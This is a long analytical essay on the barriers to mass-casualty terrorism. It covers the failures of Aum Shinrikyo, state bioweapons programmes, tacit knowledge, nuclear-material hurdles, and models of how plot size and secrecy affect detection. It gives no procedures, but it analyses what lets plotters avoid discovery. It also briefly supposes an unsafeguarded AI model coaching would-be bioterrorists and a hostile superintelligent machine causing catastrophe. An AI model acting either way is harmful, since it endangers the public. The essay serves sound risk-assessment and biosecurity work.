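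The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The sect released what it had made several times, but nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Neighbours complained about the smell after one release in 1993. Police took samples but did not test them until after the sect's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, so police work explains little of the failure. Bleek thinks the sect faced several separate obstacles, and that overcoming one would not have been enough.

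The sect's chemical attacks were deadlier. Its attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed seven people at the time, and an eighth died years later. For the attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while the Wikipedia article *Tokyo subway sarin attack* gives 14 dead and 1,000 injured. The difference in injuries is probably mostly people who went to hospital in alarm after little or no exposure. Ten people took part on the day, so 14 deaths comes to 1.4 per attacker. By comparison, one man killed 192 people by starting a fire on the subway in Daegu eight years later.

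The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had founded a commune in Oregon, wanted to keep local people from voting in a county election. They made 751 people ill with food poisoning. Since they were trying to sicken voters, not kill them, the absence of deaths is weak evidence about whether they could have killed people.

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill, but it spent very little on biological weapons. Journalists found a memo on one of its computers in Kabul that set aside $2,000 to $4,000 to start a chemical and biological programme. The American commission on the September 2001 attacks estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, at least a hundred times as much. A recruit with a biology degree had worked in an al-Qaeda laboratory in Afghanistan for only months when the American-led invasion stopped the work.

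The FBI's conclusion about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters was never tested in court, because the suspect died in 2008. If the FBI was right, the sender already had the skill, material and laboratory he needed, and faced none of the obstacles that stopped Aum. But the letters told readers what they contained and advised them to take an antibiotic, so he may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. A skilled insider might therefore have been able to kill far more than the five people who died.

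### Programmes run by states

The Soviet programme employed several thousand times as many people as Aum's inner circle. Christopher Davis, who had followed it for British defence intelligence, describes its organization in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999). Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974, had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff. The defence ministry's own sites probably employed another 15,000. Some of Biopreparat's sites were workshops, garages or cover operations, so not all the staff were scientists. The Soviet Union began this expansion just as it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons (FAS, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

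Researchers disagree about how much the Soviet government's spending achieved. Davis calls the effort to improve disease agents by genetic engineering very successful, and the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* lists genetically altered agents among the programme's achievements. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who interviewed many of the programme's former scientists, counters that its last twenty years of work produced no weapon based on such agents. Both accounts can be right, because scientists can alter an agent in the laboratory without turning it into a weapon.

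There is a similar dispute about the American programme, which ran from the Second World War until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Davis says it produced usable weapons, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it never made one that suited the armed forces. Iraq says its programme ran from 1974 to 1991. Davis reports that Iraq had filled missiles and bombs by the end of 1990, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not think it had a working weapon.

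An army wants a weapon that it can store, aim and use without killing its own soldiers, but a terrorist may not care about any of this. The political scientist Jacques Hymans makes this objection to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). He says the anthrax accidentally released from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this was an accident with an unfinished product, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. But the accident killed more than ten times as many people as the anthrax letters. It shows that what an army would call a failure can still be very deadly, though not that a small group could have made the material, since a state plant made it.

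### Why written instructions are not enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. She concludes that such work is slow and expensive and rarely produces what its sponsors expected, however much they spend. She is arguing against the standard account, which holds that an attack is only a matter of time because science keeps getting simpler and dangerous microbes are everywhere in nature. The physician Amesh Adalja (2015) describes that account in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* and had often given it in lectures himself.

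Her explanation rests on tacit knowledge. Laboratory workers constantly adjust published procedures to suit their own equipment and samples, and they seldom write the adjustments down. They could explain some of this skill if asked, but not all of it, and a newcomer learns the rest only by working with them for a long time. Microbes make the problem worse because they change, die and react to small differences in handling, whereas uranium behaves the same way everywhere.

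One of her examples is a study of bird flu that caused an outcry in 2011 and 2012, when many people feared that terrorists would copy it from the journal *Science*. The eight-page article drew on ten years of preparation and four of research by a large team in one place, much of which it could not convey.

This kind of skill belongs to teams as much as to individuals, and teams lose it easily. The American and Soviet programmes both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites, and Aum lost skill when it moved work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. The United States had the same trouble with its nuclear weapons in the 2000s, when it needed a foam for its submarine-missile warheads and the specialists who knew how to make it had retired. Continuity therefore matters as well as talent, because a team that stops work for a year may have to relearn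 its skills.

Management matters too. Soviet scientists sometimes falsified results to satisfy their superiors, and Iraq replaced competent researchers with loyal party members. South Africa left its scientists alone, but its director enriched himself with the programme's resources. None of the five programmes combined skilled people, stable funding and honest reporting for long.

Secrecy makes each of these problems worse. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article on the same subject, a hidden programme has to restrict how knowledge spreads among its own members, and it tends to choose people for loyalty instead of ability. Fear of discovery also interrupted Aum's work. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the sect assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the biological work did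 not resume until 1992.

One weakness of the theory is that it rests on only five programmes, all of which began before modern genetic tools existed. Alexander Montgomery notes that the Soviet programme had so many other problems that it is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He also wonders how such a badly run system ever made anything useful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits a few able directors and officials who shielded their staff from the worst of the mismanagement. She considers biological weapons very difficult but not unfeasible, while Hymans takes the stronger view that the lone terrorist with a basement laboratory is "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

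If she is right, a larger group is not necessarily more capable. A lone attacker has nobody to learn from, and a secret group of fifty cannot let its members talk freely. The minimum group size for a biological weapon may therefore be high, though it depends heavily on who the people are, since one very experienced person could be more capable than a thousand enthusiasts.

### Why nuclear weapons differ

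The three young physicists at Livermore designed a credible nuclear bomb without secret information, but building one also takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials cannot be grown like microbes, and producing them takes industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Governments can therefore prevent terrorists from building a nuclear bomb largely by guarding these materials. Aum had the money and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, but it never came near a nuclear weapon.

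People disagree about whether a group that stole enough nuclear material could build a bomb. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier of Harvard argued in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction: How Difficult?* (2006) that a capable, well-organized group could plausibly make a crude one. Most of the work in a state's programme goes into producing the material, which thieves would not have to do. Terrorists would also not need a weapon that was safe, reliable or light enough for a missile. A 1977 study for the US Congress had also concluded that a small group with no access to secret literature might be able to build a bomb.

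The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that a group would have to clear about twenty hurdles in a row to set off an atomic bomb. The hurdles include finding material, paying thieves who would not betray the group, recruiting skilled people willing to disappear for months, and building and moving the device. If the group had an even chance at each hurdle, which Mueller considered generous, its chance of clearing all twenty would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would be about one in 3.5 billion.

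Mueller's estimate depends heavily on the chance assigned to each hurdle. With a 90 per cent chance at each, the overall chance would be 12 per cent. The method also treats the hurdles as independent, but a group competent enough to clear ten of them would probably do well at the rest. Suppose that one group in a thousand had a 90 per cent chance at every hurdle and the other 999 had no chance. The average chance of success would then be about one in 8,000, more than a hundred times Mueller's estimate, although nearly every group would still fail.

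In 2006 Bunn calculated, as an illustration, a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of no attack in the twenty years to 2026 would be about 50 per cent, so the lack of an attack favours Mueller's view over Bunn's estimate by only about two to one. The evidence on stolen material can also be read either way. Governments have seized weapons-usable uranium or plutonium about twenty times since the early 1990s, so thieves can get it, but nearly all the seizures were far too small for a bomb.

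### Which obstacles stopped whom

Getting the material was the decisive obstacle only for nuclear weapons. Its importance for biological weapons is less clear. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that getting an agent is neither very expensive nor very difficult, and that the difficulties come later. Bleek thinks that getting a potent agent was probably the greatest hurdle for Aum, which avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police would trace the purchase. Lack of knowledge and lack of material overlap in this case, since better microbiologists would have realized sooner that what Aum had was harmless.

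Hands-on knowledge mattered less for chemical weapons than for biological ones. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when his team published its study, but with chemical weapons, he said, a properly trained person can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Training still matters, and Aum had recruited many young scientists.

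Poor organization was mostly what limited Aum's chemical work. The sect attacked the subway in a hurry because it expected police raids. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, published by START, blames fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints, and a capricious leader. Aum's members also studied plasma guns and earthquake machines. A better-run sect with the same money would probably have killed more people, though nobody knows how many more.

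Al-Qaeda was held back partly by its own choices. Philip Egert, a contributor to the 2016 debate, points out that groups such as Islamic State can kill many people on a chosen date with explosives, so they have little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work. Many groups may therefore have killed no one with biological weapons because they never seriously tried.

Warnings can affect that choice. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to" biological weapons by worrying publicly about how easy they were to make. After his own failures, Aum's leader suspected that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to waste terrorists' time. Montgomery wonders whether governments would do better to let such groups waste their efforts than to discourage them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a group left alone gets the stability it needs to succeed.

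Danzig's team compared the problem to Russian roulette, according to a press release from CNAS (2011), the think tank that published its study. Most such groups turn out to be harmless, but some do not. Aum's was one of very few serious attempts, so its failure is weak evidence that the next group like it would also fail.

### Kaufman's reply

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new epidemics early, accepts this record but thinks it is a poor guide to the future. In Kaufman (2023), *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, he admits that his claim is a strong one, since the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed five people and he expects a future in which such an attack could kill everyone. He gives two reasons for expecting this.

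First, he argues that causing a global pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent, motivation and resources. He thinks the number of graduate students who could do it is rising quickly as tools improve and companies sell laboratory work as a service, and that an AI model without safeguards could guide people with less training.

Kaufman's second point is that people who would try to kill everyone may differ from past terrorists. Terrorists use violence for political ends, and few of them would want human extinction. He worries about a few people who believe that the planet, or its animals, would be better off without humans. Such people would think a small attack caused pointless suffering, so they would not carry one out as practice. They would appear in the record of attacks only once they thought killing everyone was feasible.

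This is a good reason not to read too much into the absence of attacks. It also makes the theory hard to test, because the record would be just as empty if such people did not exist. Aum doesn't quite fit Kaufman's description. It wanted an apocalypse, but it carried on with smaller attacks and murders after its grander plans failed. Kaufman's case therefore depends mostly on whether the skill required is falling, which people can study without waiting for an attack.

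### Has the skill required fallen?

Some costs have fallen sharply. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading a human genome cost nearly $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price of custom-made DNA fell from several dollars a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents. Some tasks also require less training than they used to. iGEM, a competition in which students, many of them undergraduates, engineer microbes for useful purposes, grew from five teams in 2004 to more than 300 in 2018. Gene editing was a specialist's job before 2012, when scientists published a much easier method, CRISPR, which laboratories around the world soon adopted.

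The sociologist Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 debate, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument still holds given CRISPR, which the book does not discuss. She also asked exactly when tacit knowledge matters with the new tools and what determines how often they fail. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of her views, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks neither new technology nor AI removes the barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

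Attempts to repeat published experiments support her. In 2012 scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they had confirmed only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology then set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 leading papers. Not one paper described its experiments fully enough for outsiders to design a repeat without asking the original scientists, and by 2021 the project had completed only 50 of the experiments. These were funded professionals who worked openly and could ask for help, which a secret group could not have done. Some of the Amgen failures may have occurred because the original results were wrong, but missing instructions are a separate problem.

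Cheaper tools have not made complicated biological projects cheap. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Stricter regulation, which an attacker would ignore, accounts for some of this decline. But the decline continued through decades in which individual laboratory tasks became thousands of times cheaper, which suggests that something other than those tasks made the projects hard.

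The two sets of evidence mostly concern different numbers. Cheaper equipment and more graduates increase the number of capable people, even if the minimum group size stays the same. The replication studies are evidence against the stronger claim that people without the skill can now succeed too.

Companies that sell laboratory work might change this, because a customer can pay them to do a difficult step without recruiting their employees or having those employees' tacit knowledge. Kaufman therefore wants these companies to check both what they make and who is ordering it.

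## How far does the need for accomplices protect the public?

Paying a company to do a difficult step would help an attacker even if it saved no labour, because it avoids recruiting someone who may give the plot away. A recruit can boast, confide in a relative, lose his nerve and call the police, or already be working for them. A stranger might also notice his travel, purchases or messages.

### A simple model of secrecy

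Let q be the chance that one member gives the plot away in a given month. Assume that q is the same for everyone and that one member's slip does not make another's more likely. One person then keeps the secret for a month with probability 1 − q, and N people all keep it for t months with probability (1 − q)^(Nt). If q is 2 per cent and the plot takes a year, one person has a 0.98^12, or about 78 per cent, chance of keeping the secret. Three people have a chance of 0.98^36, or 48 per cent, and twelve have a chance of 0.98^144, or about 5 per cent.

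Nobody has measured q for terrorist plots, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives the chance that a plot stays secret for a year.

| Monthly chance that each person gives it away | 1 person | 3 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 5% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | under 0.1% |

If q is 2 per cent, needing eleven accomplices cuts a plot's chance of staying secret by a factor of about fourteen. If q is 0.5 per cent, it only halves that chance.

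In this model, risk depends only on the total number of person-months, so three people who finish in four months run the same risk as one person who works for a year. Accomplices therefore add to the risk only when they don't shorten the work in proportion. This is common, since some tasks take as long for ten people as for one.

The model also treats all groups as equally careful. Suppose instead that members of half the groups never slip, and that each member of the other half has a 4 per cent chance of slipping each month. The average is still 2 per cent, but about half of the twelve-person plots now survive the year instead of one in twenty, and nearly all of the survivors are careful groups.

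### Grimes's leak rate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model to argue that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay secret for long. He fitted his leak rate to three real scandals that insiders had exposed. These were the National Security Agency's PRISM programme for spying on internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI laboratory's unsound forensic tests. For each, he took the largest plausible number of people involved and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the scandal came out. The resulting rates ranged from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year.

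A q of 2 per cent a month is about 21.5 per cent a year, nearly 900 times his highest rate. At his highest rate, twelve plotters would have a 99.7 per cent chance of keeping their secret for a year, so the need for accomplices would give the public almost no protection.

There are good reasons not to apply Grimes's figures to terrorists. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as conspirators, though few can have known about PRISM, to be generous to conspiracy theorists. The officials he studied risked prison or their careers if they talked, whereas a terrorist's accomplice may escape prison by talking. He also left out discovery by outsiders. But he used only secrets that came out, which probably made people seem more likely to leak than they are.

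His formula also never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret. If each of twelve plotters independently had a 21.5 per cent chance of leaking in a year, their chance of keeping the secret for that year would be 5 per cent, but the formula would put it at 39 per cent.

### How plots come to light

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. Police, intelligence or security agencies stopped 128 of them. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in 66 of the 89 domestic cases among these. Intercepted messages and calls helped in eleven, and chance encounters, such as a traffic stop, in eight. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues 2010) covers 86 plots between 1999 and 2009, 68 of which were foiled. According to ExecutiveGov, four-fifths of the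 clues came from law enforcement or the public.

In one of Dahl's cases, men who planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey asked a shop in 2006 to copy a video of their weapons training to DVD. An employee worried about it overnight and then told the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and arrested its members in 2007, when two of them tried to buy machine guns.

None of the Fort Dix plotters had turned the others in, and this seems to be typical. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 extremist crimes and plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Among foiled plots to kill or injure at least four people, the police first learned of about 33 per cent from members of the community, 25 per cent from informants or undercover agents, 10 per cent from family or friends, and 4 per cent from members of the group itself. Accomplices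 therefore put a plot at risk more because extra outsiders see or hear something than because one of them turns the others in.

Recruiting is especially risky. In the same study, it cut the odds of success by 82 per cent with other factors held constant, which would lower a 30 per cent chance of success to about 7 per cent. This suggests adding a one-off risk to the model for each person approached. If one approach in five leads to an informant or a report to the police, a plotter who needs two accomplices has a 64 per cent chance of finding them safely (0.8^2), and one who needs eleven has about a 9 per cent chance (0.8^11). Brothers, or a father and son like the two attackers at Bondi Beach, avoid most of this risk because they already trust each other.

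These studies probably overstate how well the police do. Dahl examined only failed plots, so, as he acknowledges, he could not tell whether informants were just as common in successful ones. Jensen and colleagues included both, and found that the odds of success were 93 per cent lower when an informant was present. But police often send an informant only when they already know about a plot, so some of that difference may be due to the original tip. Informants may also encourage plots that would otherwise have come to nothing. Inverse's *Lone Gunmen Outnumber Lone Wolf Terrorists So We Shouldn't Fear ISIS's Twitter* describes a study of 39 convicted "lone actors", 22 of whom had been in contact with an informant or undercover agent. Some of those informants and agents had encouraged them.

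### Evidence that larger groups do better

START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) reports that larger groups succeeded more often, whereas the simple model predicts that success falls as groups grow. Among American plots from 1980 to 2015, half of those with one participant succeeded at least partly, compared with 61 per cent of those with two or three and 73 per cent of those with four or more. In another set of attackers, 30 per cent of lone attackers completed their plans, compared with about 40 per cent of both pairs and groups.

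START's explanation, which it calls largely conjecture, is that a plot needs a roughly fixed number of preparations. A lone attacker has to make every suspicious purchase and visit himself, while a group can divide them so that no single observer sees much. This fits the point about person-months.

The kind of crime may matter more. Environmental extremists, who mostly attack property, carried out 126 of the 504 plots. Burning an empty building is easier than killing people. Jensen and colleagues found that 76 per cent of property crimes achieved their aim, compared with 9 per cent of plots meant to kill or injure at least four people. If property crimes tend to involve more people, groups will look more successful even if their size does not help them keep a plot secret. START did not adjust its figures for this.

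The same data fit the model better on how long plots lasted. Of plots with up to three weeks of known preparation, 83 per cent succeeded. The success rate fell to 66 per cent for those lasting up to three months and 38 per cent for those in their fourth month, though there were only 16 of these. It then rose to 60 per cent for longer plots, perhaps because the careless groups had already dropped out. Success also fell from 68 per cent for plots with at most two known preparations to 24 per cent for those with more than ten. Some of that fall may reflect how plots are recorded, because prosecutors list preparations in detail when a plot has been stopped and they have someone to try.

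### Control against secrecy

In larger groups, members do not always want what their leaders want, a further problem that the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines in *The Terrorist's Dilemma*. Some steal, some attack targets that embarrass the cause, and some would rather talk than fight. To control them, a leader needs reports, accounts and regular contact, all of which give the police something to find. A leader who gives up these controls is safer from arrest but has less say over how members spend money or use violence.

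In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to members in Yemen to ask why they had spent $470 on a new fax machine and what had happened to the two old ones. Journalists found the message on a computer in Kabul. Such records help leaders catch waste, but investigators can also use them to learn who belongs to the organization and where its money goes.

Organization gives plotters benefits such as training and a division of labour. Volders (2016), in *Assessing the Terrorist Threat*, argues that as a group becomes more organized, the risks to its own security increasingly offset these benefits. On that view, the most effective size for a plot is somewhere between one person and a large organization, depending on how hard the attack is. One or two people may be enough for a shooting. A biological weapon might need many specialists, and any group with enough of them would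 then be at high risk of detection.

### The plot that survived its size

The September 2001 attacks involved nineteen hijackers and a network of planners, trainers and financiers, and al-Qaeda worked on the plan for more than two years. If each hijacker knew about it for an average of ten months, a monthly q of 2 per cent would have given the nineteen alone about a 2 per cent chance of keeping the secret. With a q of 0.5 per cent, the chance would have been about 39 per cent. The hijackers were either very lucky or much more discreet than the model's illustrative figure assumes.

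Secrecy is probably a large part of why the September 11 plot was not stopped, even though nineteen men carried it out. Al-Qaeda trained its members in Afghanistan, beyond the reach of American police. Most of the men assigned to control the passengers arrived in the United States only in the spring or early summer of 2001 and learned the details late, which left fewer people able to give the plan away.

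Parts of the plot did come to light. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one future hijacker had an American visa, but nobody put him on a watch list until August 2001. That month officials arrested an al-Qaeda member after his flight school in Minnesota reported him, but the FBI did not search his computer until after the attacks. An immigration officer in Florida turned away another man, probably an intended hijacker, without knowing what he had come for. In the model, a plot ends once somebody gives it away, but in practice the right official also has to hear the warning, understand it and act in time.

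### Attackers who work alone

The American letter bomber whom Joy worried about had no accomplices and avoided arrest for 17 years. If his risk of being caught had been 2 per cent a month, his chance of lasting that long would have been below 2 per cent, about the same as for the nineteen hijackers. The FBI identified him only after two newspapers published his long essay in 1995 and his brother recognized the ideas and wording.

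Many lone attackers disclose their intentions to other people before the attack, which researchers call *leakage*. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 64 per cent of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent somebody else knew specific details of the preparations. The British think tank RUSI (2016) found leakage among 46 per cent of lone actors in its own study.

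Both figures may be too high for the attackers who matter most, because leaking plans is one way to get caught and so to enter a sample. The FBI studied 52 lone offenders who carried out an attack in the United States between 1972 and 2015, and found that at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of cases, according to HSToday. If the two samples were otherwise alike, the 58 per cent and the 25 per cent would imply that people who let others know their plans were about a quarter as likely to carry out an attack as those who did not. The samples differ in period, country and definitions, so this is a rough guide at best. But Jensen and colleagues also found that plotters who expressed a threat had odds of success 79 per cent lower than those who did not.

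Members of a group can talk about the plot with each other, but a lone attacker who wants to talk has to find an outsider. His monthly risk of revealing the plot may therefore be higher than each group member's. If his risk were 4 per cent and theirs 2 per cent each, his chance of staying secret for a year would be 61 per cent, not far above the 48 per cent for a group of three.

Many lone attackers have personal connections with radical networks or once belonged to radical movements, according to *Scattered Attacks*, an article on the collective side of lone-actor terrorism. Some of their contacts may already be under surveillance. A lone attacker also still has to buy materials. In 2011 a chemical supplier alerted the FBI to a student in Texas who was gathering materials for a bomb, according to ASIS International's *Tripping Up Terrorists* (2012). The FBI had been asking businesses since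 2003 to report suspicious customers.

Leakage protects people only if somebody can tell a real threat from an empty one and act on it quickly. Before the 2013 shooting at Los Angeles airport, the gunman sent a message saying he was thinking of killing himself. His brother called the police at once and officers reached his flat six minutes later, but he had already left (Quartz, *Lone-wolf terrorists often reveal their plans well before an attack*). The attacker who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had come to the attention of a government prevention programme three times (*Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*).

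Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, judged that 72 per cent of the warning signs on a standard checklist were present before the 2018 attack in Pittsburgh. They knew the outcome when they applied the checklist, and the figure doesn't show how many people with similar signs never attack anyone.

### What a lone attacker gives up

The evidence on whether working alone helps attackers is mixed. Jensen and colleagues estimated that lone actors had about twice the odds of getting as far as using a weapon, but about 30 per cent lower odds of achieving their goal. Neither estimate can be reliably distinguished from no effect, though the pattern is what one would expect if working alone made attackers more secretive but less capable.

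A person who plots alone lacks the skills that accomplices would bring. Suppose a plot needs three unrelated skills, each of which one willing person in a hundred has. Only one willing person in a million has all three, while a group needs just one person with each. But to find those specialists, the organizer has to approach many strangers, some of whom may report him. The need for accomplices therefore protects the public from technically hard attacks in two ways, because nearly everyone needs help and looking for it is dangerous for the plotter.

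The labour an attack requires matters mainly because it takes time, during which the plot can be discovered. If an attack takes 36 person-months of work, one person needs three years and three people need one. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each month, the chance of staying secret is 48 per cent in both cases. Working alone improves the odds only if a tool or a paid service also reduces the work.

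As the minimum group size falls, a plot becomes easier to keep secret. In the model's one-year case, reducing a team from twelve to three raises the chance of staying secret from about 5 to 48 per cent, and reducing the team from three to one raises the chance only to 78 per cent. Most of the protection therefore disappears before one person can do everything. Going from three people to one also removes the need to trust anybody, which matters more to someone who has no brother or close friend willing to help.

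Companions also affect whether people go through with an attack. Jensen and colleagues found that extremists who radicalized in a small clique were 5.5 times as likely as other extremists to move on to violent crime rather than only make vague threats. Members can shame each other into carrying on, while a lone attacker has to keep up his own resolve for months. The link may also arise because people who already want to fight look for companions who agree with them.

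But a companion can also refuse. In nine of Dahl's 176 cases, the plotters called off the plan themselves. The true share must be higher, because most abandoned plans go unrecorded. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* also mentions attackers who had a change of heart, though security services stop far more plots.

One of Dahl's nine was a British man who had agreed to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001, at the same time as another attacker on a different flight. He backed out but warned no one, and the other man boarded his flight and tried to set off his bomb before passengers and crew overpowered him. A refusal can stop a plot if the person is indispensable or tells the police, but otherwise it may only make the attack smaller.

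## How many people would use such power, and what risk follows?

An attacker who needs no accomplices has none who could refuse to help or turn him in. If one person could kill millions alone, the risk would depend mostly on how many people had that ability and how likely each was to use it. Estimates from formulas that combine these two numbers range from a catastrophe within a few years to none for centuries. Almost all of the difference comes from inputs that nobody has measured.

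### The basic model

Let E be the number of people able to cause a given catastrophe, and p each person's chance of causing it in a given year. Assume that p is the same for everyone and that people act independently. The chance that none of them causes the catastrophe in a year is then (1 − p)^E, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^E. When Ep is small, the yearly risk is approximately Ep. If 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year.

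The chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^(Et). Setting this equal to one half gives the median wait, t = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − p)), by which time a catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened. For small p this is about 0.69/(Ep). Halving the number of able people (E) therefore roughly doubles the median wait, as does halving each one's willingness (p). A median wait of 100 years still leaves a 7 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the first ten.

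The formula for keeping a plot secret has the same form, but here each extra person makes an attack more likely, not less.

### Sotos's numbers

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos assumed that each person able to end civilization with an engineered disease has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of doing so in any year. For the first of his two estimates of how many people have that ability, he counted about 180,000 who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. That implies 0.18 attacks a year on average, so the median wait for the first is 0.69/0.18, or 3.8 years.

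He then allowed that an attacker might need money to hire scientists and buy equipment, as well as knowledge. About 2,755 people and families had at least $1 billion, and with the same p the median wait would be 251 years. If an attack required $10 billion, only 228 people and families would have enough, and the wait would be about 3,000 years.

| Who counts as able | Number | Yearly risk | Median wait |
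|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of five or more articles on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 16.5% | 3.8 years |
| Sotos's larger example of skilled biologists | 30,000 | 3% | 23 years |
| Sotos's smaller example | 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 years |
| Owners of at least $1 billion | 2,755 | 0.28% | 251 years |
| Owners of at least $10 billion | 228 | 0.02% | 3,040 years |

Neither count measures ability. Writing five articles shows that somebody knows laboratory methods, but many Soviet scientists knew them too and still spent years failing to turn altered microbes into weapons. A billionaire would have to hire people who might talk, so the public would regain the protection that accomplices provide. Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative.

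The larger count also fits poorly with what has happened since. If 180,000 people had been able to end civilization from the end of 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, the world would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of reaching October 2026 unharmed. Many attempts to end civilization would presumably fall short and leave witnesses, yet no small group is known to have killed more than five people with a disease. This is evidence against the larger count even if civilization's survival proves little, since people can only look back on years it survived.

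Sotos also shows how much one unusual person can change the result. If one of the 2,755 had a 15 per cent chance of acting each year and the rest stayed at one in a million, the median wait would fall from 251 years to 4.2, and that person would account for 98 per cent of the risk. A survey of what typical scientists or billionaires want would therefore be almost useless for estimating the risk, which depends on the few people a survey is least likely to reach.

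His title refers to another use of the same arithmetic. Adding one more dangerous actor, human or machine, with the same p shortens the median wait by 28 days if there are already 3,000, but by less than seven hours if there are 30,000. He concludes that people should worry less about a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, than about ordinary software that makes biology easier for large numbers of people. This follows only if E is already large. He allows that a very hostile machine with a p of 5 per cent a year would count as much as 50,000 people, which would greatly increase the risk if only 3,000 people had the ability.

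### Cooper and the silent sky

Joshua Cooper had applied a similar idea to other planets in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). The Fermi paradox is that intelligent life ought to be common if the Earth is ordinary, yet nobody has found any sign of it. Cooper's answer is that every species that reaches its space age almost immediately uses its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, then destroys itself when one individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

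In the model, E therefore quickly becomes very large, so even a tiny p gives a short median wait. The number of surviving civilizations halves with each median wait. About one civilization in a thousand remains after ten median waits, and about one in 10^24 after eighty, which would empty any galaxy.

Cooper's explanation requires every civilization to fail in the same way. A species that learned to stop epidemics early, or that had almost no members who wanted to kill everyone, could survive to be noticed. The silence also has other possible explanations, such as life being very rare, so the silence is poor evidence for any particular value of p on Earth.

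### A yearly chance or a lasting trait

Sotos assumes that each able person has a one-in-a-million chance of acting each year, independent of earlier years. If instead one able person in a million is permanently willing and acts at once, while everyone else never would, the first-year risk for 180,000 people is the same 16.5 per cent. But if nobody acts that year, nobody in the group is willing, and later risk comes only from newcomers. If 9,000 newly trained people join each year, they add 0.009 willing people a year on average. The median wait before someone acts is then (0.693 − 0.18)/0.009, or 57 years, instead of 3.8.

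Both versions are too simple. People who have been harmless for years can lose a job, fall ill or join a sect, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters had worked in the field for some twenty years before the letters killed anyone. Others lose interest in violence as they get older. Still, "one in a million" a year and "one in a million" in a lifetime are very different claims, and writers often don't say which they mean.

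### What airline pilots suggest about p

Airline pilots are one of the few large groups whose members can each kill a hundred or more people on almost any working day. Investigators have attributed four airliner crashes since 1981 to a pilot's deliberate act: in Tokyo in 1982, Morocco in 1994, Namibia in 2013 and the French Alps in 2015, when the Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 others. Four more crashes are disputed or unexplained: SilkAir Flight 185 in 1997, EgyptAir Flight 990, Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, and a China Eastern flight in 2022.

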